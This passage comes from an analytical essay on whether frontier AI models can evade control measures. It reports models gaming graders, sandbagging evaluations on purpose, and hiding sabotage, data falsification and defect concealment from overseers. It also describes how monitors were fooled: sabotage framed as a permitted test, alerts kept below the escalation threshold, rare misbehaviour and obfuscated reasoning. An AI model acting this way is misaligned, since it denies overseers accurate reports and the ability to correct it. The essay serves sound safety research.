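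Results are mixed when models are compared under the same monitor. In April, Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In September, the newer Mythos 5.1 only matched Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, and was slightly behind it when the monitor couldn't see their reasoning. But on LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 had the highest rate of unnoticed success of any model Anthropic had released.

These differences are also small. The September version of SHADE-Arena has 24 side tasks, so a model that always completed one undetected and never any of the others would score about 4 per cent. If the April version was similar, a single task could explain Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6.

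Low scores might also reflect unwillingness, since Mythos Preview refused some side tasks more often than other models. But on the tasks it refused, no model succeeded undetected, and a version not trained to refuse harmful requests did slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to sabotage, so its true ability could still be higher.

### How models give themselves away

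Many early models failed at concealment because they mentioned the side task in their reasoning, where the monitor could read it. Anthropic reports in its 2025 account of SHADE-Arena that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often avoid this when told to. Later Claude models were worse at controlling their chain of thought in CoT-Control, so the ability to keep a side task out of the reasoning did not improve steadily with general capability.

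Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 became worse at hiding the side task when they reasoned more. At maximum effort, they attempted it in over 90 per cent of runs but mentioned it in their reasoning nearly every time, and Opus 4.6's rate of completing it unnoticed fell to zero. Mythos Preview could reason at length without mentioning the side task.

Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning even at maximum effort. Its success on SHADE-Arena was almost the same whether extended thinking was off, at low effort or at maximum effort. Some of the improvement in concealment may therefore be a by-product of models getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought. If so, concealment could keep improving even if models got no better at judging what looks suspicious.

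Other concealment skills haven't improved in the same way. Anthropic gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, and then had another model question them. Opus 4.6 kept the secret better than Mythos Preview, and no model was very reliable over a long conversation.

A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving so rarely that testers never see it. A model that misbehaved once in every 10,000 runs would escape a 4,000-run test about two-thirds of the time, but would misbehave about 100 times in a million real runs. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time, which should produce about 40 actions in 4,000 runs. When the prompt included a random number, Opus 4.5 acted 19 times, Opus 4.6 eight times and Mythos Preview twice. When models had to find their own source of randomness, none of them acted, and Anthropic found the same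 for Mythos 5.1. So far this skill seems separate from general capability.

Choosing when to act may matter more. In LinuxArena without extended thinking, about 44 per cent of the side tasks that Mythos 5.1 completed went unnoticed (22 out of 50). If the chances were independent, three in a row would go unnoticed about 9 per cent of the time. But a monitor may miss the same kind of sabotage every time. Given instructions designed to make it selective, Mythos Preview narrowed its SHADE-Arena attempts to a single task that the monitor consistently missed. A model that could find such a weakness by itself could exploit it repeatedly. Mythos Preview couldn't reliably find such weaknesses, even with the instructions. On Minimal-LinuxBench, they led it to choose the wrong tasks, and the monitor caught a larger share of its attempts.

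### GPT-6 Astra and its monitors

Astra is much more capable than its predecessors in general. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. But Astra hid sabotage better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol in only some tests, whereas it should have done so in every test if concealment simply rose with general capability.

OpenAI built working copies of some of its internal services and gave Astra and Sol ordinary programming jobs there. It also told them to commit sabotage without the monitors noticing, for instance by disabling monitoring or releasing an unapproved model. It gave step-by-step guidance in some runs and left the models to work out the method in others. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the model's reasoning, especially with guidance and at low reasoning effort.

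The same sabotage almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI published one of the exceptions, in which Astra presented the sabotage as a permitted test and the monitor accepted this. In another test, Astra had to break out of a restricted software environment while working on ordinary programming tasks. It sometimes got past the monitor that read only its reasoning, but never past the one that saw everything.

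OpenAI's everyday monitoring is less specialised because it has to cover many kinds of misbehaviour and decide which alerts are urgent. Astra had some success keeping its sabotage below the threshold for calling in the security team. The system might still flag such a case as less urgent, but a slow response can be almost as bad as no alert, as in the Hugging Face incident.

In one SHADE-Arena task, Astra and the weaker model, Sol, leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol disguised them more subtly. Astra usually put them where they stood out, though OpenAI says it was no less intent on hiding them. One side task is little evidence, but it shows that a more capable model isn't always stealthier.

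### Catching deliberate underperformance

Sabotage usually leaves a suspicious action for a monitor to find, such as a changed setting, but sandbagging may leave only a wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, so the share of wrong answers rose from 15.2 to 31.1 per cent. If the models made as many honest mistakes as before, about half of their wrong answers were deliberate, but a monitor could not tell which ones from the answers alone.

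OpenAI ran a similar test on Monorepo-Bench, an internal set of programming tasks. This table shows the share of deliberate failures that monitors caught when OpenAI told the models to underperform and avoid detection.

| Test | What the monitor saw | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Reasoning only | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| WMDP | Everything | Close to zero | Close to zero |
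| Monorepo-Bench | Reasoning only | Did not underperform | 0% |
| Monorepo-Bench | Everything | Did not underperform | 2.1% |

Sol's reasoning almost always revealed that it was sandbagging on WMDP, while Astra's rarely did. This comparison is the clearest sign that covert sandbagging has improved with general capability, although it covers only two models. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought probably explains much of the difference. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning but did not ask it to avoid detection, Astra did not try to hide its sandbagging on WMDP.

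The monitor that saw everything did no better than the one that read only reasoning, but the two had different purposes. The reasoning-only monitor looked specifically for sandbagging, whereas the other was the first stage of OpenAI's general monitoring system. The general monitor missed nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on WMDP, even though it was obvious to the specialised monitor from Sol's reasoning. The general monitor's low scores are therefore partly due to its own weakness, and a specialised monitor that saw everything might catch more.

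Even so, OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's ability to underperform undetected among the release's most important safety findings. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that could fail those tests convincingly might get weaker safeguards than it needs.

Astra could also distort a test of monitorability. When told to be less monitorable on impossible programming tasks, it cheated in ways harder to detect from its reasoning. Sol's monitorability barely changed under the same instruction. Astra could not make itself more monitorable when asked, so developers can't fix the problem with an instruction.

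### Fewer attempts do not mean less skill

Astra looks much safer in tests where nobody tells it to misbehave. In Apollo Research's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. When asked follow-up questions, though, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or didn't correct them.

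The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. The news site Transformer reports a concern that Astra may be behaving well to pass.

The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated AI company, where it helped with safety research. The institute found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals. Its earlier study also found no sabotage by four other models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Those models could barely tell the simulated programming sessions from real ones, which makes their good behaviour more convincing. But if every model scores zero, the test can't show whether the inclination to sabotage research is rising or falling.

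Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. The same institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity problems. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade internet access. Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, so it might act differently towards real suppliers.

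None of this shows that Astra lacks the skill to do harm. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gave models a very hard problem and a chance to cheat by attacking a planted target. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But Astra could attack the target successfully when OpenAI told it to, so its score of zero reflected its tendencies rather than its ability.

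A fall in sabotage attempts can hide a growing skill at sabotage. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model attempts sabotage in 36 per cent of runs and gets away with 10 per cent of its attempts, so unnoticed sabotage occurs in 3.6 per cent of runs. A newer model attempts it in only 0.17 per cent of runs but gets away with 20 per cent of its attempts, so unnoticed sabotage occurs in 0.034 per cent of runs. That is about a hundredth as often, even though the newer model is twice as good at sabotage. The relevant change for control is the rise in the success rate per attempt from 10 to 20 per cent.

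Better concealment can also make a model seem better behaved than it is. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' work with Codex. A monitor that judged the models' behaviour from their reasoning flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor were only 47 per cent as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. We don't know whether the monitor was that much worse at judging Astra, whose chain of thought reveals less. But OpenAI could see directly whether a model had attacked the planted target, so at least part of the improvement in Astra's behaviour is probably real.

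## Does a low score show that a skill is weak?

Several of the most reassuring results so far are low scores. Models almost never managed to reason inside disguised text, and GPT-6 Astra's sabotage almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw everything it did. But a test score only shows that a model can do at least that well, and an inability argument depends on the model being unable to do better.

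### Lower and upper bounds

A model's success rate in a test can be lower than the rate it could reach if it tried its hardest with the best prompts, tools and training. If a safeguard fails once this best rate reaches some threshold, the developer has to show that the best rate is below the threshold. A low test score isn't enough to show this, because the best rate could still be above the threshold, whereas a score above the threshold shows that the model has the skill, unless lucky guesses or questions it saw in training inflated the score.

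Repeated failures don't by themselves show that a skill is weak. If a model fails 5,000 times in a row, its true success rate is probably no higher than about 0.06 per cent, but only with the same prompt, the same tools and the same effort from the model.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests put no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a weaker model, but exhaustive testing will reveal if it misses any of them. The paper therefore predicts that giving the model more time or computation won't expose its concealment, though improving the evaluator might. The argument assumes the concealment has survived the evaluators' efforts to remove it, so it leaves open whether they can train it away.

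A high score on a control-critical skill is therefore more reliable evidence of strength than a low score is of weakness. Astra could not have faked its high control over its chain of thought, but its failure to hide a long calculation might have several explanations.

### Three reasons for a low score

The simplest reason a model can get a low score despite having the skill is poor prompting or tools. *Frontier Lag* argues that unless testers report how they tried to elicit an ability, a claim about that ability is really a claim about the testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR on certain agentic tasks, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

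*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that agents can fail because of refusals, broken infrastructure or CAPTCHAs. A person can clear these obstacles in a handful of tasks but not in hundreds, so the paper recommends small, closely supervised tests for finding the most that an agent can do. For control, this upper limit often matters more than average performance, since a misaligned model might wait for a favourable opportunity.

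OpenAI allows for refusals by counting them as correct. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3 per cent, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. With refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as correct, it scored 90 per cent. OpenAI calls this kind of figure a conservative upper bound, but that holds only if Astra did not deliberately choose wrong answers instead of refusing, because the adjustment does not count those as correct.

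A model may also score low because it has had too little practice. Developers train models intensively for programming and hardly ever for evading monitors, so a programming score is close to the model's best, while an evasion score may reflect something like a first attempt. Part of any measured lag could come from this difference. In the invented example from earlier, the evasive skills reached a 50 per cent success rate 20 points later than the ordinary skill. If practice would remove 8 points of that lag, the real lag would be 12. Practice doesn't always help, as Anthropic found when it tried to train an older Claude model to reason subtly, but nobody can tell how much it would add without trying it.

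The third possibility is sandbagging. According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that a model might underperform on dangerous-capability tests because people told it to or because it chose to. It might choose to, for instance, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Astra has underperformed covertly when told to, so sandbagging is harder to dismiss in its successors.

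All three can produce the same score, but they have different remedies. Better prompts and tools address the first, and training on the skill addresses the second. Training might also overcome sandbagging, if the model can't resist the training.

### Training a model to stop underperforming

Researchers usually study sandbagging in models that they have made to underperform, because they then know how much ability is hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to do this. Researchers can instruct a model to do badly, or train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The most common way to recover the hidden ability is to train the model on a small number of correct answers.

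Recovering an ability that a model is hiding is difficult when the evaluators are weaker than the model and can't tell which answers are correct. Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, studied this case in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, a red team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90 per cent of cases when instructed to. A blue team then tried to recover its ability in olympiad mathematics, science and programming.

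The blue team had only weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It also had ten answers it knew were correct. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare it to resist.

| Retraining | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
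| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | Almost always none |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| Both, Llama as supervisor, when the model could tell training from deployment | 36% in mathematics, 60% in science |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When a weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor found convincing. When the rewards came from the ten verified examples, the model hardly ever tried a correct answer, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Imitation broke the habit of answering wrongly, and the model then gave some correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

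Ten examples can't teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. If the training had used thousands of examples, it might have created the skill instead of revealing it.

Suppose developers knew that their training recovered at least a share r of a model's ability. They could then turn a score after training into an upper bound:

a ≤ s / r

If the model scores 30 per cent after training and r is 0.88, its true ability is at most about 34 per cent. If r is 0.36, as in the mathematics test where the model could recognise training, the limit is about 83 per cent. The score could therefore support a claim that the model lacks the skill if r is 0.88, but would be nearly useless as evidence if r is 0.36.

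In that last test, the model could cooperate during training, which left little to correct, and then sandbag again afterwards. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning then partly restored it. An upper bound on any other skill therefore depends on evaluation awareness, the skill that lags least, staying weak. Developers would need to make training and deployment indistinguishable to the model, including in the format of the prompts.

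The researchers also acknowledge that real sandbagging might be harder to remove. They instilled the behavior with brief, narrow training, so it may have been more superficial than sandbagging that a model developed by itself. The tasks were also short, and a model doing a week of research could underperform in many more ways, such as by reading the wrong data file.

### Skills with no answer key

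Mathematics and programming are convenient because people can check the answers. The researchers could measure how well the training worked by marking the answers against a key, even though the blue team mostly had to rely on weak supervisors. Evasive skills vary in how easily they can be checked this way.

Testers can score evaluation awareness against known answers, at least when they have both real and artificial transcripts. They could train a model to tell the two apart and measure how accurate it becomes. A model's control over the form of its chain of thought is also easy to score.

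When a model attempts subtle sabotage, a program can check whether it completed the harmful task, but not whether anyone would notice, since that depends on who is looking. If trainers reward the model for getting past one monitor, they may learn how well it fools that monitor but little about how it would do against a different reviewer. Good demonstrations are also scarce, because successful sabotage by definition goes unnoticed. Collusion is even harder to elicit, because trainers would have to bring out the skill in several copies of the model at once.

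Trainers can't write out examples of hidden reasoning for a model to imitate, because the steps take place inside the network. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that training by imitation may stop working if future models use English in their own unusual ways or reason in internal numbers instead of words.

When a skill has no answer key, one possible approach is to recover ability in a subject that has one and see whether other abilities return too. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested a method that shifts a model's activations along one direction, close to their value in honest answers. Across eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about as much as retraining did. A direction derived from primary-school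 science questions also brought back hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding.

This is promising because it suggests that evaluators may not need the answers to the questions they care about. But Le and colleagues also found that the direction differed depending on whether instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had produced the sandbagging. Developers who suspected a new model of choosing to sandbag would not know how the sandbagging arose or what honest answers look like, whereas researchers in an experiment know both. Knowledge that a model can state in a multiple-choice test is also probably easier to recover than a skill such as judging what a reviewer will overlook.

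### How evaluators qualify their own results

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report relies on an inability argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, says the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many later claims depend on this one. Anthropic reasons that it has seen no sign of severe covert misalignment, and that it would have seen one if models can't hide such misalignment.

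A little arithmetic shows how much this assumption carries. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerously misaligned, and c the chance that tests and monitors would reveal this if it were true. If they never raise a false alarm, then after a clean record

P(misaligned) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose p is 10 per cent. If c is 95 per cent, a clean record lowers the risk to about 0.6 per cent. If c is 20 per cent because the model is good at hiding, the same clean record lowers the risk only to about 8 per cent.

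Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that c is high. Kumari reports that Anthropic concedes models may understand how it tests and monitors them better than researchers believe, and that this would also make it less confident that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic therefore intends to keep some arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring during deployment. This is sensible but only partly solves the problem, because monitoring also fails if models are good enough at evading it.

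Tests of general capability have problems too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident about an internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a developer can't measure how much general capability has risen, it can't use that rise to estimate how much an evasive skill has improved.

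Apollo Research refused to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence, but its doubts were about the model's inclinations rather than its ability. According to OpenAI's system card, in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning effort Astra said it might be in a test, and Apollo could see the model's chain of thought on only two of the three days of testing. Even if Astra had behaved well for months without suspecting a test, that would not show the most it could do if it tried.

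The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when it acts as an agent, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### What a credible upper bound would include

The first requirement is to train a copy of the model on the evasive skill itself. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, treats such fine-tuning as evidence that a model isn't hiding its ability, because a scheming model could not evade the training without a sudden and significant jump in capability. Ryd and colleagues later found that a model could resist much of its training just by recognising it. This makes the argument less reassuring, though the researchers had built in both the cues and the sandbagging.

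The template also lists more ordinary failures. The demonstrations may be poor or suit a different model, and what the model learns from them may not carry over to new tasks. Developers should therefore first show that their method can recover a skill known to be hidden in a model, and that skill should be of the kind they are testing for, because recovering hidden mathematical skill is not enough to show that the method could recover hidden skill at sabotage.

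A second requirement is a margin for abilities that testers missed or that people discover later. OpenAI acknowledges that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools could bring out more ability than its tests did. The template suggests conservative thresholds for this reason. The faster a skill rises with general capability, the larger the margin must be. In the invented example, a model with a general score of 155 succeeded at the steep evasive skill 3.4 per cent of the time. If better elicitation had the same effect as 5 more points of general capability, the model would succeed about 16 per cent of the time. Adding a few percentage points to the measured rate would badly underestimate this, so developers should estimate the score of a model one or two generations better.

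Developers also need to repeat the tests during training. Astra's control over its chain of thought rose especially during reinforcement learning, so a reassuring result from early in that stage could have been out of date by the end. Repeated tests also make sandbagging harder to hide. If a model learned to sandbag partway through training, its score on a skill might suddenly drop, or stop rising while related skills improved, and either change would look suspicious. A model that could sandbag before the skill emerged would show no such change, and floor effects could hide the early stages of a real rise.

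Published tests of evasion still fall short of this. OpenAI prompted Astra to evade its monitors, and Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for sabotage. The models' low scores are evidence of what they do with instructions alone, but don't yet establish how weak the skills are.

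## Does training against monitors teach evasion?

Training that rewards evasion could bring out more skill at it than instructions do, and developers might train models this way by accident. Suppose a monitor reads a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and the developer deducts reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model can keep its reward by cheating less or by leaving its plans out of the chain of thought. Both have happened in experiments, sometimes at different stages of the same training run.

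### When hiding pays

Suppose a model can do a task honestly or take a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the grader. In this invented example, the shortcut earns a reward of 1, and getting caught subtracts 2. Honest work earns only 0.5 on average because the model often fails. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of shortcuts that the model plans openly, an open shortcut earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. If it catches only 20 per cent of hidden ones, a hidden shortcut earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

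Hiding also has a cost, since a model that can't write freely may make more mistakes. With these numbers, hiding beats honest work only if it costs less than 0.1. In general, it does so when

G − qL − c > H

where G is the reward for the shortcut, q is the chance of getting caught while hiding, L is the penalty, c is the cost of hiding and H is the average reward for honest work.

Doubling the penalty L to 4 cuts the value of the hidden shortcut to 0.2, which makes honest work the better choice, but it also doubles the gain from every improvement in hiding. If hiding took no effort, a model with less than a 12.5 per cent chance of getting caught would again do better by cheating. Raising H, the reward for honest work, doesn't increase the gain from hiding. If H rose to 0.7, the original hidden shortcut would be worth less than honest work even if hiding took no effort.

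Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes tries. If one attempt in a million is a successfully hidden shortcut, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the run will include about ten. A model that is bad at hiding shortcuts is therefore less likely to learn to hide them. Once it succeeds a few times, training makes further successes more likely, so the skill could lag behind general capability for a long time and then improve quickly.

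### Penalties for bad reasoning

In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect of penalising a model for reasoning about a particular kind of cheating. The reasoning disappeared but the cheating continued, as Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues recount in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025). Process supervision means rewarding or penalising a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer.

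Skaf and colleagues tested whether the missing reasoning had moved inside the network or was still in the text in disguise. They trained small models on tasks where written reasoning helped, and used a simple filter to penalise certain words in that reasoning. In one task, which involved tracking a coin through a series of flips, the model learned to avoid the penalty and still got 98 per cent of the answers right. When the researchers altered part of the disguised reasoning, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model was still using its written steps, but in a form the filter didn't catch.

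This meets the team's definition of steganographic reasoning, which depends on the monitor. A filter that searches for fixed words is much easier to evade than a language model that can interpret the text. The team also introduced the penalties in stages so that the model could learn the task first. Even so, only one of three training runs succeeded within six hours. The model's initial weakness at this skill seems to have given some protection, even with a crude monitor.

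Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used a language model as the monitor. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks whose graders had known flaws:

- In programming, code had to pass two tests that the model could see, while a hidden third test showed whether it really worked.
- In mathematics, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
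- In formalisation, the model translated theorems into a language that a computer can check, and the grader tested only whether the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass.

In one version of the training, models earned extra reward when the monitor found no sign of cheating. On programming tasks, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have concluded that the monitor had solved the problem.

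The same training also made the reasoning look better. The researchers used Emmons and colleagues' method to score its coverage from 0 to 4, where 4 means it contains everything needed to reach the answer.

| Training reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

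Adding the monitor raised coverage in programming and mathematics, but the monitor became worse at identifying which answers involved cheating in all three tasks. The reasoning stayed almost perfectly readable, so a developer who relied on readability and apparent completeness would have missed this decline.

### Losing sight of a model without a monitor's pressure

In mathematics and formalisation, the reasoning became misleading even when models were rewarded only for the task. Anwar and colleagues found chains of thought that looked like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, followed by answers that exploited the grader. Pressure from the monitor made this happen sooner and more severely.

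In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found the same problem in larger models. They asked models to do one thing and rewarded them for another, without grading their reasoning. In one task, they set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, they asked the model to compare two answers that people had liked equally, and rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In a third, they asked for working code but rewarded code that failed some of its tests. For comparison, they trained matched models with rewards that fitted the instructions.

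The models with the wrong rewards cheated in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the matched models. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating. Most of the models kept reasoning about the instructions while their answers broke them. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words.

This does not necessarily mean that the models had learned to deceive anyone. Writing too much requires no plan, so a model can learn to do it without ever mentioning it. In the terms of the invented example, a model loses almost nothing by leaving such a shortcut out of its reasoning. Without a monitor, training rewards neither hiding the shortcut nor disclosing it. Training may therefore build no skill at concealment unless concealment is rewarded, as the missing-incentive argument holds, but overseers could still lose sight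 of what a model is doing.

A model can also learn evasion from the documents it is trained on. In a 2026 experiment described in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Haskins and colleagues trained a model on invented documents. Some taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Others described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it planning to conceal defects. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody penalised the model's chain of thought. The model still kept denying defects, while its reasons for doing so became harder to read. This supports the argument that knowledge of safeguards helps a model evade them.

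None of these experiments shows a clear trend with general capability. Yan and Hewitt used two sizes of gpt-oss, about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. On their main measure, the larger model was easier to monitor in one task and harder to monitor in the other two. Repeated runs of the same model often differed by more than the two sizes did.

### When penalties reduce the cheating itself

Cheating on the programming task really did fall at first, so a penalty can change behaviour before the model learns to evade it. In mathematics and formalisation, cheating also rose more slowly with the monitor than without it, but making the improvement last is harder.

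Anwar and colleagues managed this by adding a reward for reasoning that helps predict the answer. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. If P(answer | reasoning) is the probability of an answer after a given chain, the reward depends on

log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all 16 chains)

Suppose an answer has a probability of 80 per cent after its own reasoning and 20 per cent on average across the 16 chains. The difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If the reasoning is plausible but could have preceded any of the answers, the two probabilities are equal and the difference is zero. The difference estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is how much one tells us about the other.

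With this term added, the model unlearned cheating in programming and never began cheating in mathematics. In formalisation, it cheated much less but didn't stop. The model was still being trained against the monitor, so the difference seems to have come from keeping its reasoning tied to its answer. It couldn't easily present a cheating answer as innocent in its reasoning without losing the extra reward.

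The researchers also checked whether a stronger model would exploit the new reward, for example by repeating its answer in its reasoning. They trained gpt-oss-120b under an ordinary prompt and under one that explained how the reward worked and how to exploit it. The share of reasoning chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 26.0 per cent. Explicit attempts to exploit the reward rose only from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, and the average reward barely changed. The reward therefore held up in this test, although the copying suggests that a model that understands its training well could exploit it more.

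Evasion also depends on whether the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. According to Yan and Hewitt, Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning becomes obfuscated when the two conflict. A developer creates this conflict by rewarding a model for cheating and penalising it for mentioning cheating. If the grader has no flaw, cheating earns no extra reward and the model has little to hide, so penalties on reasoning are likely to be safest when developers need them least.

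### Restoring reasoning that a monitor can use

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by three of the same researchers and David Krueger, moved the reward for informative reasoning to a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses. It focuses on the least informative chains of thought and limits how much it can change the answers the model gives after any given chain. This limit discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

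The team tested the method on the model that had learned to evade a monitor on programming tasks and on a copy of Haskins and colleagues' customer-support model. The method reduced bad behaviour and made what remained easier to catch.

| Model | Cheating or denial, before | After | Share caught, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

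Multiplying the averages gives a rough rate of undetected misbehaviour, which fell from about 85 to 17 per cent in programming and from 34 to 2 per cent in customer support. False alarms in programming rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent, and the share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent.

Without the limit on changes in the answers, cheating in programming fell further, to 10.7 per cent, but only 20.7 per cent of programs really worked. More than two-thirds therefore failed even the visible tests, so some of the fall in cheating came from the model getting worse at programming.

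The method also restored some of the monitorability that gpt-oss-120b lost when it was trained to reason more briefly. On the science questions used in training, it recovered 56.3 per cent of the loss and kept 80.2 per cent of the reduction in reasoning length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42.4 and 23.6 per cent of the loss. The claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates these results.

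For control, it matters whether training removed the evasive skill or only made the model less inclined to use it. In programming, most of the improvement came from the model starting with different reasoning, which it could already turn into correct code, so the change looks more like one of inclination. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. On the science questions, however, the method doesn't seem to have strengthened the model's ability to control its chain of thought, which showed no meaningful increase after accounting for length.

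Other methods try to teach disclosure directly. Yan and Hewitt had another model compare outputs that had earned different scores and infer what a flawed reward favoured. They then trained the original model to mention what the reward favoured in its reasoning. The monitor caught 85 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent, but the models still cheated 79 per cent of the time. Some correctly trained models also began to look suspicious. The method is therefore better at exposing a bad reward than at preventing its effects.

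*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for admitting that something researchers added to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced it. The model gets 4 points if it follows the hint and says so, loses 2 if it follows the hint silently or falsely claims to follow it, and gets nothing if it neither follows nor mentions it. This rewards honesty about the hint, but the model also scores higher by following the hint openly than by ignoring it. If the hint were an invitation to cheat, the best strategy would be to cheat openly. Such a scheme is therefore safer with harmless hints, where the developer only wants to teach disclosure.

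*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that MacDermott and colleagues got limited and inconsistent gains in 2025 from rewarding a monitor's accuracy, possibly because a right-or-wrong signal gives a model little information about how to improve its reasoning.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that showed graders the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes (attempts at a task). The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic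 hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it.

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure, searched its earlier training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

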